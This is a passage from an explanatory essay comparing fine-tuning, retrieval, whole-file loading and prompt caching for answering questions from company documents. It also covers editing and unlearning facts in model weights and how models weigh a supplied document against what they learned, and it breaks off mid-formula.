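Fine-tuning beat retrieval most clearly in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026). With help from GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, the researchers wrote more than 10,000 questions about events in 2024, each "multi-hop", meaning that the model must combine several facts to answer it. They tested three models of about 7 billion weights whose training data ended before those events. The original models scored 28–33%, where guessing gives 25%. Continued pretraining raised scores to 32–39%, retrieval to 65–75%, and fine-tuning on questions and answers to 81–88%. The order was the same on an older set of science questions.

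Those last scores are hard to interpret because the fine-tuned models could have learned facts, the multiple-choice format or even habits of the question writers, such as making the correct option longer. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote two questions for every 200-token passage. The researchers trained on DeepSeek's questions and tested on GPT-4's, so the fine-tuned models had practised on the same passages that the test covered. These models also had an added component trained to pick one of four options, while the retrieval system had to name the right letter after seeing three examples. The study did not include training on questions about other events, which would have helped to separate these effects, or a fine-tuned model with retrieval.

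The questions were also multi-hop only in a limited sense. Each came from one short passage, so a single good search result could supply every fact the answer needed. If the facts were in separate documents, the search would have to find them all.

*Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with a similar split of the data. The researchers used user manuals from the carmaker BMW and its internal reports on vehicle defects, which were full of part numbers and abbreviations. GPT-4o wrote as many questions as it could about each passage, and the researchers used more than 10,000 from each collection for training and others for testing. Retrieval consistently beat fine-tuning for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama models. With retrieval, a small open model did about as well as GPT-4o.

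In both studies, then, the training questions came largely from the same passages as the test questions. But at BMW the models had to write the answers themselves, and GPT-4o judged whether these were correct. The models also trained for only one or two passes over the data instead of 20. It's hard to say which difference matters more. If the multiple-choice format explains most of Yang's result, an employee who types a question about hotel limits will not benefit from it.

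The BMW study also measured what a correct answer costs once human work is included. Let G be the cost of running the system once, V the cost of checking the answer, H the cost of finding it by hand, S the share of answers that are correct, and R the chance that a user tries again after a wrong one. The expected cost is

(G + V + H(1 − R)(1 − S)) / (1 − R(1 − S))

The researchers set V at $0.10 and H at $1. If R is 0.5 and G is too small to matter, a system that is right half the time costs about $0.47 per correct answer, and one that is right 90% of the time costs $0.16. Retrieval cost more to run because it adds text to every request, but it had the lowest total cost. On the defect reports, an unadapted model cost $1.43 per answer, more than doing the work by hand.

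### Known facts and model size

Nearly all these comparisons used models from 2023 and 2024, and many used small ones, so it matters whether retrieval becomes more or less useful as models grow. To study this, Singh and colleagues trained models with 30 million to 3 billion weights from scratch on up to 100 billion tokens of web text, then added retrieval from other text of the same kind. Their experiment concerns pretraining, not fine-tuning, but it directly measures how much retrieved passages add to what a model has already learned.

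They fitted the results with a formula for the loss, which here is lower the more probable the model finds the correct answer:

L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − C · (10⁹/N)^δ · (10N/D)^ζ · log(1 + ηR/10⁹)

N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens and R the number of tokens in the searchable store. P(N, D) is the loss without retrieval, and everything after the minus sign is the reduction from retrieval. The remaining letters are constants fitted for each test. When δ is positive, smaller models gain more from retrieval. On questions that people had typed into Google, δ was 0.60, so a model with a tenth as many weights gained about four times as much, given the same number of training tokens per weight. Smaller models gained more on seven of the nine tests. The two exceptions were tests of common sense and multi-step reasoning.

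On the multiple-choice tests, however, larger and better-trained models generally gained more correct answers from retrieval. A passage can make the right answer more probable without making it the most probable one. Given the travel policy, a small model may assign a higher probability to both $300 and $180, while a larger one may also recognise which of them applies to London. The trend suggests that stronger models will make better use of uploaded files, but the largest model tested had 3 billion weights, far fewer than a current commercial model.

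Retrieval also helped with text the model had already seen in training. For models with at least 728 million weights, searching their own training data gave 72% to 92% of the improvement in loss that they got from searching new text. So a passage is useful partly as a reminder. New facts may still matter a lot, because both sets of text came from the general web and most of the new set covered familiar subjects. A model has no prior knowledge of a private travel policy, and Ovadia's group found much larger gains on recent events than on academic subjects.

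### Facts, style and skill

Common advice is to use fine-tuning for style, format and skill, and retrieval for facts. *T-RAG* (2024), a report on building a system for one organisation, recommends fine-tuning for matching the tone of the organisation's documents and retrieval for information that changes often. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still makes much the same distinction.

There is good evidence from customer service that fine-tuning can teach a model how staff talk while teaching it almost none of the information customers need. In *Knowledge Augmented Finetuning Matters in both RAG and Agent Based Dialog Systems*, Cai, Wu and colleagues (2025) used about 3,000 real conversations between a mobile phone company's staff and its customers. They measured how closely a model's replies overlapped with the staff's wording, on a scale from 0 to 100, and how often the replies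 contained the information the customer wanted. Without access to the company's records, GPT-3.5 scored 4.8 for wording. A fine-tuned GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, scored 17.3 but gave the right information only 1.1% of the time.

But fine-tuning can teach facts if the training text is varied enough, as the news articles and the work on synthetic text show. In *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026), fine-tuning raised the share of expected facts that appeared in farming advice by 22 to 25 percentage points. The researchers suspect this was partly because the models began to use knowledge they already had. For GPT-4o mini, precision fell by 11 points, so the fuller answers came with more unsupported statements. The researchers did not compare fine-tuning with retrieval.

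A model can also pick up style and skill from its context, so the other half of the advice is too simple as well. In the customer service study, putting five example conversations in the prompt raised GPT-3.5's wording score from 4.8 to 11.4 without any training. Fine-tuning still did better, but it used 1,926 conversations.

To test skill learning, Lampinen and colleagues invented a procedure that resembles taking a derivative in calculus but follows different rules, such as turning bˣ into xᵇ and replacing "sin" with "meep". The model saw worked examples, either in context or in training, and then had to apply the rules to new combinations. With few examples, it did better when they were in context. Adding more hardly changed the in-context results, whereas fine-tuning kept improving. These experiments were preliminary, and the researchers scored answers by overlap with the correct one,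 so a nearly right formula earned partial credit. Still, the results suggest that the number of examples matters more than whether the lesson is a fact or a skill. A company with four sample expense reports can put them in the prompt, but fine-tuning becomes more attractive if it has thousands.

### Training a model to use retrieved passages

The two methods can also divide the work, with fine-tuning teaching the model how to read retrieved passages and the passages supplying the facts. Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *RAFT*, compare this to preparing for an open-book exam. Each training example contains a question x, the document d* that holds the answer, and several distractors d₁ to dₖ, which do not. The model learns to write some reasoning r that quotes d*, followed by the answer y. Training lowers

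L(θ) = − log p(r, y | x, d*, d₁ … dₖ; θ)

In some of the examples the researchers leave out d*, which pushes the model to memorise those answers. They trained Llama 2 7B this way and compared it with the same model after ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers. The first test below covers medical research, and the second covers Wikipedia, with questions that need more than one document. The other three require working code that calls a given library.

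| Method | PubMedQA | HotpotQA | Hugging Face | Torch Hub | TensorFlow Hub |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieval only | 58.8 | 0.0 | 26.4 | 8.6 | 43.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 59.7 | 6.4 | 61.1 | 84.9 | 86.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, plus retrieval | 71.6 | 4.4 | 42.6 | 82.8 | 60.3 |
| RAFT without the reasoning | 68.3 | 25.6 | 59.1 | 86.6 | 83.2 |
| RAFT | 73.3 | 35.3 | 74.0 | 85.0 | 86.9 |

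Adding retrieval to the ordinary fine-tuned model lowered its score on four of the five tests. In Ovadia's test on recent events, retrieval still helped the fine-tuned models, though less than it helped the original ones. A model fine-tuned only without documents may not use them correctly. In one example, the model was asked to name a screenwriter and gave the title of a film from the retrieved text.

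RAFT avoided that loss, but its gains were uneven. On two of the coding tests, it was no better than ordinary fine-tuning without documents. On the Hugging Face test, its whole advantage came from the reasoning that GPT-4 had written for the training data. HotpotQA was the only test where training with documents brought a large improvement even without that reasoning. The very low scores for retrieval alone are weak evidence about its ability to supply facts, since the researchers attribute them to answers in the wrong style.

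Cai's group applied a similar idea to the mobile phone company. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on conversations and the records the search had found for each one, errors included, so that training resembled real use. The fine-tuned model gave customers the information they wanted 14.5% of the time, against 6.3% for GPT-3.5 with the same search and no fine-tuning. That is a striking result for such a small model, but the success rate is still too low for practical use.

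The search can be trained as well. Lawton, Samuel and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, fine-tuned the embedding model, the answering model or both, and averaged the results over four combinations of models. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected wording exactly:

| What they fine-tuned | HotpotQA, % correct | Hours | PopQA, % correct | Hours |
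| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 10.3 | 0 | 12.6 | 0 |
| Embedding model | 11.1 | 3.5 | 18.2 | 0.4 |
| Answering model | 28.4 | 23.8 | 32.1 | 2.9 |
| Both, separately | 29.3 | 27.4 | 40.6 | 3.2 |
| Both, jointly | 29.5 | 49.3 | 41.6 | 8.0 |

Here the gains from training the search model and the answering model did add up. Training both raised accuracy on HotpotQA by 19.0 points, almost exactly the sum of the separate gains. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, it raised accuracy by 28.0 points, slightly more than the sum of 25.1. Better search results help more when the answering model is trained to use them.

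Separate training improved the embedding model much less on HotpotQA than on PopQA. The share of relevant documents among the top five results rose from 19.1% to 21.4% on HotpotQA and from 17.4% to 30.8% on PopQA. Search is harder when a question needs several documents, because the second document may share little with the question, so the model can find it only after reading the first.

Training both models jointly, as in REALM, gave about the same accuracy as training them separately and took roughly twice as long or more. But separate training needs labels that show which document answers which question, and a company with a folder of policies and a log of employees' questions probably doesn't have them.

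## When does a model fail although the answer is in the files?

Suppose an employee asks whether booking a $280 room in London needs permission. One passage in the travel policy allows $300 a night in London, and another, several pages later, requires a manager's approval for any room above the general limit of $180. The system has to find both passages, and the model has to combine them.

If the search finds each passage with a probability of 0.9, independently of the other, and the model uses them correctly with a probability of 0.95, the chance of a right answer is

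0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

For a question that needs n passages, where r is the chance of finding each one and u the chance that the model uses them correctly, this becomes

P(correct) = rⁿ · u

The chance drops to 69% with three passages and 56% with five. For a two-passage question, raising r to 0.95 would increase the chance to 86%, while a model that never made a mistake would increase it only to 81%. The formula simplifies by assuming that the search finds each passage independently. If it tends to find both passages or miss both, the chance is higher than 77%. The formula also assumes that the text reached the index intact, which is not always true.

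### Losing the answer before the model reads it

*The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (Hamilton, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes the extraction problem in safety manuals for factory machines, where much of what workers need to know is in diagrams, warning icons and connector layouts that may not appear in the extracted text. Tables can also lose their structure. Software that reads a table of hotel limits column by column may output a list of cities followed by a list of amounts, and the model then has to guess which amount belongs to which city. On a scanned page, a 3 misread as an 8 turns $300 into $800. The later steps run normally on the damaged text, so nobody gets an error message.

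A system can avoid text extraction by giving the model an image of the page, but models misread images too. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a score of 73.4% for that model on Chartography, a test of reading charts, when it has no other tools, up from 44.8% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. The newer model still gets about a quarter of the test wrong, and its main competitors score slightly lower.

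Cutting the text into chunks can separate a rule from its heading. If "London" appears only in the heading and the $300 limit comes a page later, the chunk with the limit may not mention the city. The search is then less likely to find that chunk, and even if the model receives it, nothing in it shows which city the limit applies to. *LongR* (2026) suggests a similar reason for retrieval's poor results on LongBench v2, a set of difficult four-choice questions about long texts. Passages that resemble the question may leave out the context needed to connect the evidence. One model trained to search repeatedly scored 28.4% on this test, where guessing gives 25%. It had only 7 billion weights, though, so a larger model might have done better with the same passages.

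Even an intact chunk can't help the model if it ranks too low to be retrieved. In *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 1,124 questions about 103 novels and gave each model the three 512-token chunks that best matched each question. The models ranged from GPT-4o to Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet all of them scored between 43.5% and 52.3%. On two thirds of the questions, either every model was right or every model was wrong. The retrieved chunks probably determined most of the results, since such different models would otherwise be unlikely to succeed and fail on the same questions so often.

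Some questions can't be answered from a few passages. For example, a company might ask how many of its 300 supplier contracts renew automatically. A search that returns ten chunks can supply at most ten renewal clauses, so a model that counts them may give a plausible number that is much too low. It is safer to ask the model about each contract separately and count the answers with ordinary software, but the model then has to read all 300 contracts.

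### How well models read long inputs

Loading whole files removes the ranking problem, since every passage is in the context window, but the model still has to find the right ones. According to the summary in *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (2026), Liu and colleagues found in *Lost in the Middle* (2024) that the accuracy of early long-context models followed a U shape. The models used information near the beginning or end of the input better than information in the middle.

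More recent tests show that length still matters, though much less for some models than for others. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models at lengths from 8,000 to 1 million tokens. Its overall score averages performance over a range of lengths, giving longer ones more weight. When the upper limit of that range rose from 128,000 to 1 million tokens, the score fell by 24.3% on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 8.5%, while GLM-4.7, without its reasoning mode, lost 60.5%.

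Scores fell most on finding information. GPT-5.2 still scored 98 out of 100 over the longer range on learning a task from examples in its context, but it fell from 88 to 47 on finding particular items in a long text and from 75 to 31 on picking out the passages that answer a question. Some of these losses may not be reading errors, because the researchers cut out the middle of any text that was longer than a model's context window.

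Accuracy can also fall at input lengths well within the limits of most current models. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Median accuracy loss at the longer length was 10.4 percentage points, although one model lost none. Most models also invented more answers about people or things that were not in the documents, with the rate for GLM 4.5 Air rising from 3.4% to 12.4%.

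The newest models have almost solved the problem of finding one item in a long text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives results from September 2026 on a test that hides eight similar items in a long input and asks for a particular one:

| Length of input | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 91.5% | 100% |
| 512,000 to 1 million tokens | 73.8% | 96.3% |

Huang and colleagues used the same kind of test for finding items, but scored it differently, so GPT-5.2's 47 doesn't belong in this table.

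Connecting several pieces of information over such lengths is harder. In one test, the model reads a long list of one-way links between points. With an input of a million tokens, Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 for finding the points that link directly to a given one, but 79.4 for following links outwards from a point, according to Agentpedia, a website that summarises Anthropic's published results. Its score for following links was 91.1 at 256,000 tokens. Opper's *GPT-6 Astra*, a vendor's page of independent test results, lists 81% for that model on long-context reasoning, well below its scores for finding hidden items. The London question is more like these harder tests because the employee doesn't mention approval limits, so the model has to notice that a rule elsewhere in the policy applies.

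### Whole files, one search or several

A model can answer incorrectly even when all the files are in its context. Hamilton and colleagues compared loading whole files with retrieval on 162 questions about the three machines, using two small models, GPT-5.4 mini and nano. With all the manuals in the context, about 248,000 tokens, the models answered 73.1% of the questions correctly. With embedding search, which gave them inputs of about 8,400 tokens, they answered 65.4% correctly. Keyword search did worse than either. In 52 cases only the model with the full manuals was right, but in 27 only the model with retrieved passages was.

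The smaller nano model with the full manuals scored 70.4%, slightly more than the mini model with embedding search, at 67.3%. The median time per answer was 2.8 seconds with the manuals loaded and 4.0 seconds with embedding search. All these accuracy figures are probably a little low, because the expert answers sometimes relied on information missing from the text. In those cases, the grading model marked systems wrong for correctly replying that the manuals did not contain the answer.

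Du and colleagues also tested repeated searching by the model itself, often called agentic search, with up to eight searches per question. These are four of their results, as percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Context window | One search | Up to eight searches | Whole book |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | 200,000 | 47.6 | 64.8 | 13.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1 million | 48.8 | 50.1 | 49.6 |
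| GPT-4.1 | 1 million | 50.7 | 58.1 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 million | 50.1 | 60.6 | 79.6 |

The 13.9% for Claude Opus 4 is a poor measure of how well it reads, because the researchers counted every book that didn't fit into its context window as a failure. When they included only books that fit, loading the whole book beat a single search by an average of 10.9 points and repeated searching by 4.4. A large window isn't enough, since GPT-4.1 mini could take in the whole book but did no better with it than with retrieved passages. The single search was also at a disadvantage in this comparison because it supplied only about 1,500 tokens.

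Repeated searching fixed many failed retrievals. When the models could search again, at least one of them correctly answered 72.6% of the questions that none had answered after one search. This measure is generous because a user normally has only one model. Accuracy fell as the number of searches rose, probably because harder questions needed more searches and because irrelevant passages built up in the context. DeepSeek-R1 was less accurate with repeated searches (40.3%) than with one (48.8%).

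The models that did well often recognised when they lacked evidence. Du and colleagues measured how often a model was wrong when it chose to answer after a single search. Models that were wrong less often tended to do better when they could search repeatedly, with a rank correlation of 0.6. An overconfident model stops searching too early. When models could search only once, overconfidence helped slightly, because guesses were sometimes right and refusals scored nothing.

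A model that can search repeatedly may not need embeddings. Sen, Kasturi and Lumer (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, gave AI agents 116 questions about long conversation histories. The agents generally answered more accurately with grep, a tool that lists every line containing a given word or pattern, than with embedding search. The results also depended strongly on the software that ran the agent, even with the same conversations. For documents, *Keyword search is all you need* (2026) reports that an agent with keyword tools performed about as well as ordinary retrieval with five chunks.

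The main weakness of keyword search is that it misses synonyms, but an agent can make up for this by trying "lodging" or "accommodation" if "hotel" finds nothing. A search for "hotel" in a travel policy may also return dozens of irrelevant lines about breakfast and parking. *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) points out that such matches waste an agent's steps, and proposes using relevance scores to guide the keyword search.

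Agents don't have to be elaborate. *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026) tested a single model that reads both text and images and typically used its tools only twice per question. It matched or beat every more complex system that the researchers could score with the same official program, including one that first summarised the documents page by page, which took an average of 43 model calls per document. Comparisons across papers are less reliable. Another competitor's score fell by 8.9 points when the researchers used the official program, a drop as large as many of the differences between methods.

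The methods rank differently across these results, and earlier studies also reached contradictory conclusions. Giving the model whole files tends to produce better answers when the text fits in the context window and the model reads long inputs well. Repeated searching works better for larger collections if the model can tell when it has found enough.

### What each question costs

Model providers charge by the token, so a method that reads more usually costs more. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens. A file of 250,000 tokens therefore costs

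250,000 × $8 / 1,000,000 = $2.00

for every question, while five retrieved chunks of 800 tokens cost 3.2 cents. Output costs $40 per million tokens with any method, or about 1.2 cents for an answer of 300 tokens. In the study of factory manuals, loading everything cost 26 times as much as embedding search.

Prompt caching can remove most of this difference. The provider stores the numbers the model computed while reading the file, called the KV cache, and reuses them for the next question. The cached text has to be identical and come at the start of the prompt, so the file goes first and the question last. Reading from the cache costs $0.20 per million tokens for Fable 5.2, one fortieth of the normal input price. In September 2026, Anthropic cut its price for this repeated reading by 75%, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

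At these prices, the input for one question costs:

| What the model reads | Tokens | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five retrieved chunks | 4,000 | $0.032 |
| Whole file from the cache | 250,000 | $0.05 |
| Material found by an agent | 20,000 | $0.16 |
| Whole file without a cache | 250,000 | $2.00 |

The figure of 20,000 tokens is what the simple agent for long documents used. With a cache, loading the whole file costs less than using such an agent and not much more than retrieval. Hamilton and colleagues counted every token at full price, although they put the manuals in the same order in every prompt, as caching requires. With a discount as large as Anthropic's, the mini model's cost for the full manuals would fall from 18.6 cents per question to about half a cent, slightly less than its cost with retrieval.

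The saving depends on how many questions arrive while the cache exists. If the first reading costs the normal input price, the average cost of n questions is

($2.00 + $0.05 × (n − 1)) / n

This comes to 24.5 cents for 10 questions and 7 cents for 100. Providers may charge separately for storing text in the cache, as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Astra. They also discard caches that go unused for a while, so caching saves almost nothing on a file consulted once a day. Retrieved chunks benefit less from caching because they change with every question.

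Training removes the document from the prompt altogether, but someone has to pay for it in advance. If training costs F and saves s per question, it pays for itself after F/s questions. As a rough guide to F, Han and colleagues' figure of 142 times the original length, for an 8-billion-weight model to match retrieval, comes to 35.5 million tokens of generated text for a 250,000-token file. Having Fable 5.2 write them would cost $1,420 for the output alone. The number of questions needed to recover that sum depends on the alternative:

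- 710 questions, if the company would otherwise load the whole file without a cache.
- 28,400 questions, if it would read the file from a cache.
- About 44,400 questions, if it would retrieve five chunks.

A company with 500 employees who each ask one question a week would take about 20 months to reach the last figure. If the policy changes before then, the company has to redo part of the work. These estimates exclude the training run, testing and the cost of hosting a custom model, so the real numbers are higher.

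Using a cheaper model to write the text does little to help training pay for itself if the company can also use that model for answers. GPT-5.4 mini costs $4.50 per million output tokens and would write the same amount of text for $160. But reading five chunks with it costs only 0.3 cents, so training would need about 53,000 questions to pay for itself. Training saves more if it lets a company replace an expensive model with a small one, but in BMW's tests retrieval already made a small open model about as accurate as GPT-4o.

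### Finding the missing passage

Combining keyword and embedding search helps because the two methods miss different passages. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) tested this in a system that answers questions about past conversations. The system answered 95.2% of questions correctly with both methods, 94.0% with embeddings alone and 93.4% with keywords alone. The gains were small, probably because the system could try again after a failed search. Combining the methods may matter more in a system that searches only once.

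Reranking helps when the first search finds the right passage but ranks it too low. The software computes the chunks' embeddings before anyone asks a question, while a reranker processes the question and the chunk together. It can therefore score a passage about rooms above $180 as relevant to a $280 booking, even if the passage never mentions London. Jiang and colleagues report large improvements from using language models as rerankers. However, reranking can't recover a passage that the first search missed, such as one that isn't among the 50 chunks it returned.

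Software can restore context to chunks that have lost their heading by adding the document's title and section headings to each chunk before computing its embedding, or by having a model write a sentence describing where the chunk belongs. A chunk that begins "Travel policy, hotel limits, London" is easier to find and interpret. Abonizio and colleagues found that retrieving whole news articles worked much better than retrieving chunks. This is indirect evidence that adding context helps, though a whole article contains far more context than a heading.

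When the search fails anyway, the model should decline to answer or search again. In the London example, 19% of questions fail because at least one passage is missing, and only 4% because the model misuses passages it has. A model that always recognised missing evidence could replace most of the wrong answers with refusals. Developers who want this behaviour also have to score refusals above wrong answers in their tests, because scoring them equally favours models that guess.

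Missing evidence is hardest to recognise when the retrieved text looks complete, as the $300 limit for London does without the approval rule. For questions about permission, the model can search separately for exceptions and approval rules before it answers, even when the first result looks sufficient.

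## How are facts corrected, and what happens when file and model disagree?

Suppose the company raises its general hotel limit from $180 to $210. In a system that searches the policy, someone uploads the new file, and the software extracts the text again, splits it into chunks and embeds them. The old chunks must then be deleted from the index. With 800-token chunks that overlap by half, the sentence about the limit is usually in two chunks, so replacing only one leaves the old limit in the other. If the new version also adds a paragraph near the start, every later chunk begins in a different place. Replacing all 24 chunks is usually easier than working out which ones changed.

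The help desk of the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures, rebuilds its index when a source file changes (*RCSB PDB AI Help Desk*, 2026). Its software detects changes by computing a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if any character in the file does. It builds a complete new index beside the old one and then swaps it in, so the service keeps running during the update. It can check a shared folder for changes every fifteen minutes.

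Other copies of the old figure are harder to find. Some systems save their answers to common questions, and any saved answers that contain $180 have to be deleted too. The provider's prompt cache doesn't need clearing, because the system reuses it only for identical text. A slide deck for new employees may still contain the old figure, and so may the policy's own rule about manager approval. If the author updates one page of the policy but forgets the other, the policy contradicts itself, and re-indexing won't fix that.

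To correct a fine-tuned model, the company has to train again instead of replacing a sentence. It first has to generate new rewrites of the policy, because the old ones give the $180 figure in many different wordings. By the earlier estimate, changing that one number takes about 1.4 million tokens of new text. If the company used an adapter, it can discard the adapter and retrain from the original weights.

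### Editing one fact in the weights

Knowledge editing is meant to avoid this work by changing a single fact directly. The best-known method is ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues published in 2022. To find where a model retrieves a fact, they added noise to the subject's name until the model stopped giving the right answer, then restored its internal activations one at a time to see which brought the answer back. Restoring activations in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, was particularly effective.

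ROME treats a weight matrix W in one of these layers as a lookup table. A vector k that represents the subject goes in, and a vector v = Wk with information about the subject comes out. The software searches for an output v* that makes the model write the new answer for the subject k*, then changes the matrix to

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*. The matrix C summarises the inputs this layer receives from ordinary text, and including it keeps the change small for those inputs. The edit needs no rewrites and takes little computation.

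However, a new general limit changes more than one answer. A $200 room in Leeds no longer needs a manager's approval, and the gap between London and everywhere else shrinks from $120 to $90. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced a test of whether edited models get such consequences right. After an edit that makes someone the son of Johnny Depp, for example, the model should also name Lily-Rose Depp as his sister. The leading editing methods often failed to update the related facts. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of them, which favours retrieval for questions like the one about the $200 room.

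Like further training, repeated edits can also cause catastrophic forgetting. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) found that repeated edits gradually distort the directions in the weight matrices that matter most for general abilities. The model loses earlier edits and may eventually write nonsense.

Newer methods remain reliable over many more edits. *HiEdit* (2026) describes one that selects different layers for different facts. In its examples, both early and recent edits still worked after 20,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B, while competing methods often lost the early ones or produced garbled text. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) studied two other methods that remain stable over 20,000 edits. Both rescale each new edit using running statistics from the previous ones, and removing this step made performance collapse immediately.

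Even so, *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) found that 10,000 edits worked far less well when made one after another than when made all together. A company that edits its model might therefore do better to keep a list of all its corrections and apply the whole list to the original model each time.

The large totals may also be a poor guide to a travel policy, where many corrections concern the same few subjects. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tested related edits to the same subject. On Llama 3.1 8B, its method's overall score fell from 67.3% after 20 consecutive edits to 59.2% after 40.

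Some researchers now store corrections outside the model's weights. LightEdit, the method in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026), selects the stored edits relevant to a question and uses them when the model answers. This is similar to retrieval, but from a list of corrections instead of documents.

### Deleting a file

Sometimes a company has to remove information without replacing it, for example because someone left an employee's home address in the policy. In a retrieval system, the company deletes the file's chunks and embeddings, and can then search the index for the address to check that it is gone. Copies may remain in backups, logs, saved answers and past conversations.

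Marking a file as withdrawn is less reliable than deleting it, because the search may still return it. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) examines this risk for AI agents that act on stored records. The misleading record is the organisation's own former policy, so it passes every provenance check.

Removing information from weights is called unlearning. The most reliable way is to train again without the file. Cheaper methods keep training the existing model, but push its predictions for the unwanted text in the opposite direction. They minimise something like

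L(θ) = L_keep(θ) − λ · L_forget(θ)

where L_forget is the loss on the text to remove, L_keep is the loss on other text, and λ sets the balance between them. If λ is too small, the address remains, and if it is too large, the model gets worse at everything else.

It is also hard to show that unlearning has worked. A model that can't answer a question about the address may still complete the sentence that contained it, just as Allen-Zhu and Li's models could reproduce biographies but not answer questions about them. Researchers have also recovered supposedly unlearned facts by training a model briefly on related text, or by storing its weights at lower precision.

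Deletion is much easier if the company trained an adapter on that file alone, because it can remove the whole adapter. If the adapter covers 50 files, the company has to train a new one on the other 49. In either case, the company must also delete the generated rewrites, which may repeat the address.

### When the document and the model disagree

A model fine-tuned on the old policy may later receive the new one as a file. Its weights then favour $180 while the file gives $210, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) explains that they also use the term when two passages in the context disagree, or when a model's own knowledge is inconsistent and its answer changes with the wording of the question.

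Early research found that models trusted their training too much. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions that a model had answered correctly from a passage and replaced the answer in the passage with another name or number. One altered passage stated that the United States had declared war on Taiwan in 1917, instead of Germany. The researchers then calculated a memorisation ratio:

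M = pₒ / (pₒ + pₛ)

Here pₒ is the share of questions for which the model kept the original answer, and pₛ the share for which it adopted the substitute. A model that keeps the original 20% of the time and adopts the substitute 50% of the time has a ratio of 29%. The remaining 30% of its answers are neither, and are usually wrong.

For T5 models, the ratio on familiar questions rose from under 15% with 60 million weights to at least 50% with 11 billion. This was a less worrying sign for larger models than it seemed, because much of the effect came from the training. The models had learned from one retrieved passage per question, which didn't always contain the answer. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) trained a different model with many passages per question, and that model's ratio was below 3.6% on one set of questions and 8.5% on another.

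Longpre and colleagues' remedy was to add altered passages to the training data, which lowered the ratio on training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%. It also trained the model to repeat whatever a passage said, true or false.

By 2024, researchers were more worried about models following wrong documents. For *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) collected 1,294 questions on topics such as drug doses, sports records and news, each with a document that contained the answer. They then altered the answers in the documents by varying amounts, multiplying some numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 60.8% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 31.3%. When the document was right and the model was wrong, both followed the document about 90% of the time, so Claude's greater resistance to false documents did not make it harder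 to correct.

Models were less likely to accept a document's value when it was far from their own answer. Without a document, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of a certain drug as 20 mg, when the reference value was 30 mg. It accepted a document's value of 30 mg or 45 mg, but not 300 mg. Models also followed the document less often when they had assigned a high probability to their own answer. Both tendencies are sensible, but models can still accept small errors in a document.

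Models released since then defer to supplied text even more readily in some tests. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked models 450 short questions, such as who directed a given film, and put a sentence with a false answer before each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. These rates include questions the models couldn't answer anyway, since GPT-5.5 got only 62% right without the sentence. When the models had already given their own answer in the conversation, they switched to the false one about 85% of the time, and about 71% of the time for the best-known subjects.

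Instructions made a much larger difference. When the prompt told the models to use only the document, all five models in the study followed the document every time. When the prompt told them to rely on their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the document 6.1% of the time and Claude 7.6%, but DeepSeek V3 did so 70.8% of the time.

Longer and more convincing passages are harder for a model to ignore. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) also told models to answer from their own knowledge. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. The model was also unreliable when told to use only the passage, scoring about 31 points lower when the passage was implausible than when it agreed with the model's knowledge.

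### Should a model defer to the file?

These results describe a dilemma because always following documents lets a company update a model's answers simply by changing a file, but also lets anyone else who can change the file make those answers false. A model that favors what it learned in training over the file resists both kinds of change.

Which mistake matters more depends partly on how often the documents are right. Let p be the share of disagreements in which the document is right, a the chance that the model then answers correctly, and b the chance that it keeps its own correct answer when the document is wrong. If one of the two is always right, the model's accuracy is

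p · a + (1 − p) · b

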